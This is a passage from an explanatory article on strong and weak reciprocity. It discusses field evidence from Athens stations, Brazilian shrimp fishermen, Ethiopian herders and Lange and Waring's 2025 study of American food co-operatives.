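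The experiment provides less evidence on whether punishment keeps stations clean. Most people in Athens followed both norms, and Nikiforakis doubts that such infrequent punishment could explain this by itself. Many people probably avoid littering because they learned as children that it was wrong. He adds that a small chance of a confrontation may still deter some of the others.

### Returned favours outside the laboratory

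None of this counts against positive reciprocity. Guala suggests that people may find it easier to give up a chance to exploit someone than to pay to punish them, even when the two cost the same. A person who returns a favour also has less reason to fear revenge than someone who punishes.

Behaviour in experiments seems to predict some cooperation in real life. Bowles and his co-authors cite a study of Brazilian fishermen who catch shrimp in traps. A fisherman who cuts bigger holes in his traps lets young shrimp escape, which preserves the stock for everyone but reduces his own catch. Fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game also cut bigger holes. In Ethiopia, 49 groups of herders managed shared forests, and groups with more conditional cooperators planted more trees. But the fishermen and herders would go on using the same waters and forests, so their cooperation could have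 been strong reciprocity, weak reciprocity or a general concern for others.

Lange and Waring (2025), in *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives*, studied returned favours without an experiment. They analysed the purchases of 1,528 people in 35 American food clubs, whose members buy in bulk to get wholesale prices. A distributor may sell flour only in 25-pound bags. If three members want 10, 8 and 4 pounds, they are 3 pounds short, and nobody gets any flour unless someone buys extra.

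Suppose the member who wanted 4 pounds takes 7. Lange and Waring call this cooperation if he would still rather buy 7 pounds than none, and altruism if he would rather have kept his money. Either way, he may hope that the others will help him with a different item later. Lange and Waring found that members often returned such help directly, and sometimes indirectly through other members. In most clubs, they could identify members who reciprocated consistently. They found more reciprocity than most experiments do.

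Lange and Waring's study shows that reciprocity is common in these clubs, but not whether it is strong or weak. Members order together every week or month, so even a selfish member has good reason to return a favour. Lange and Waring say that members who make sacrifices must hope to recover their losses on other items. The researchers also lacked data on how much each member valued a purchase, so some apparent favours may have involved no sacrifice.

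An earlier study of such clubs found that members gave away 58% of their money on average in a dictator game. This suggests that many of them weren't purely selfish, but giving in that game isn't evidence of reciprocity. A better test would be whether members who are about to move away are more likely to help people who recently helped them than to help everyone else.
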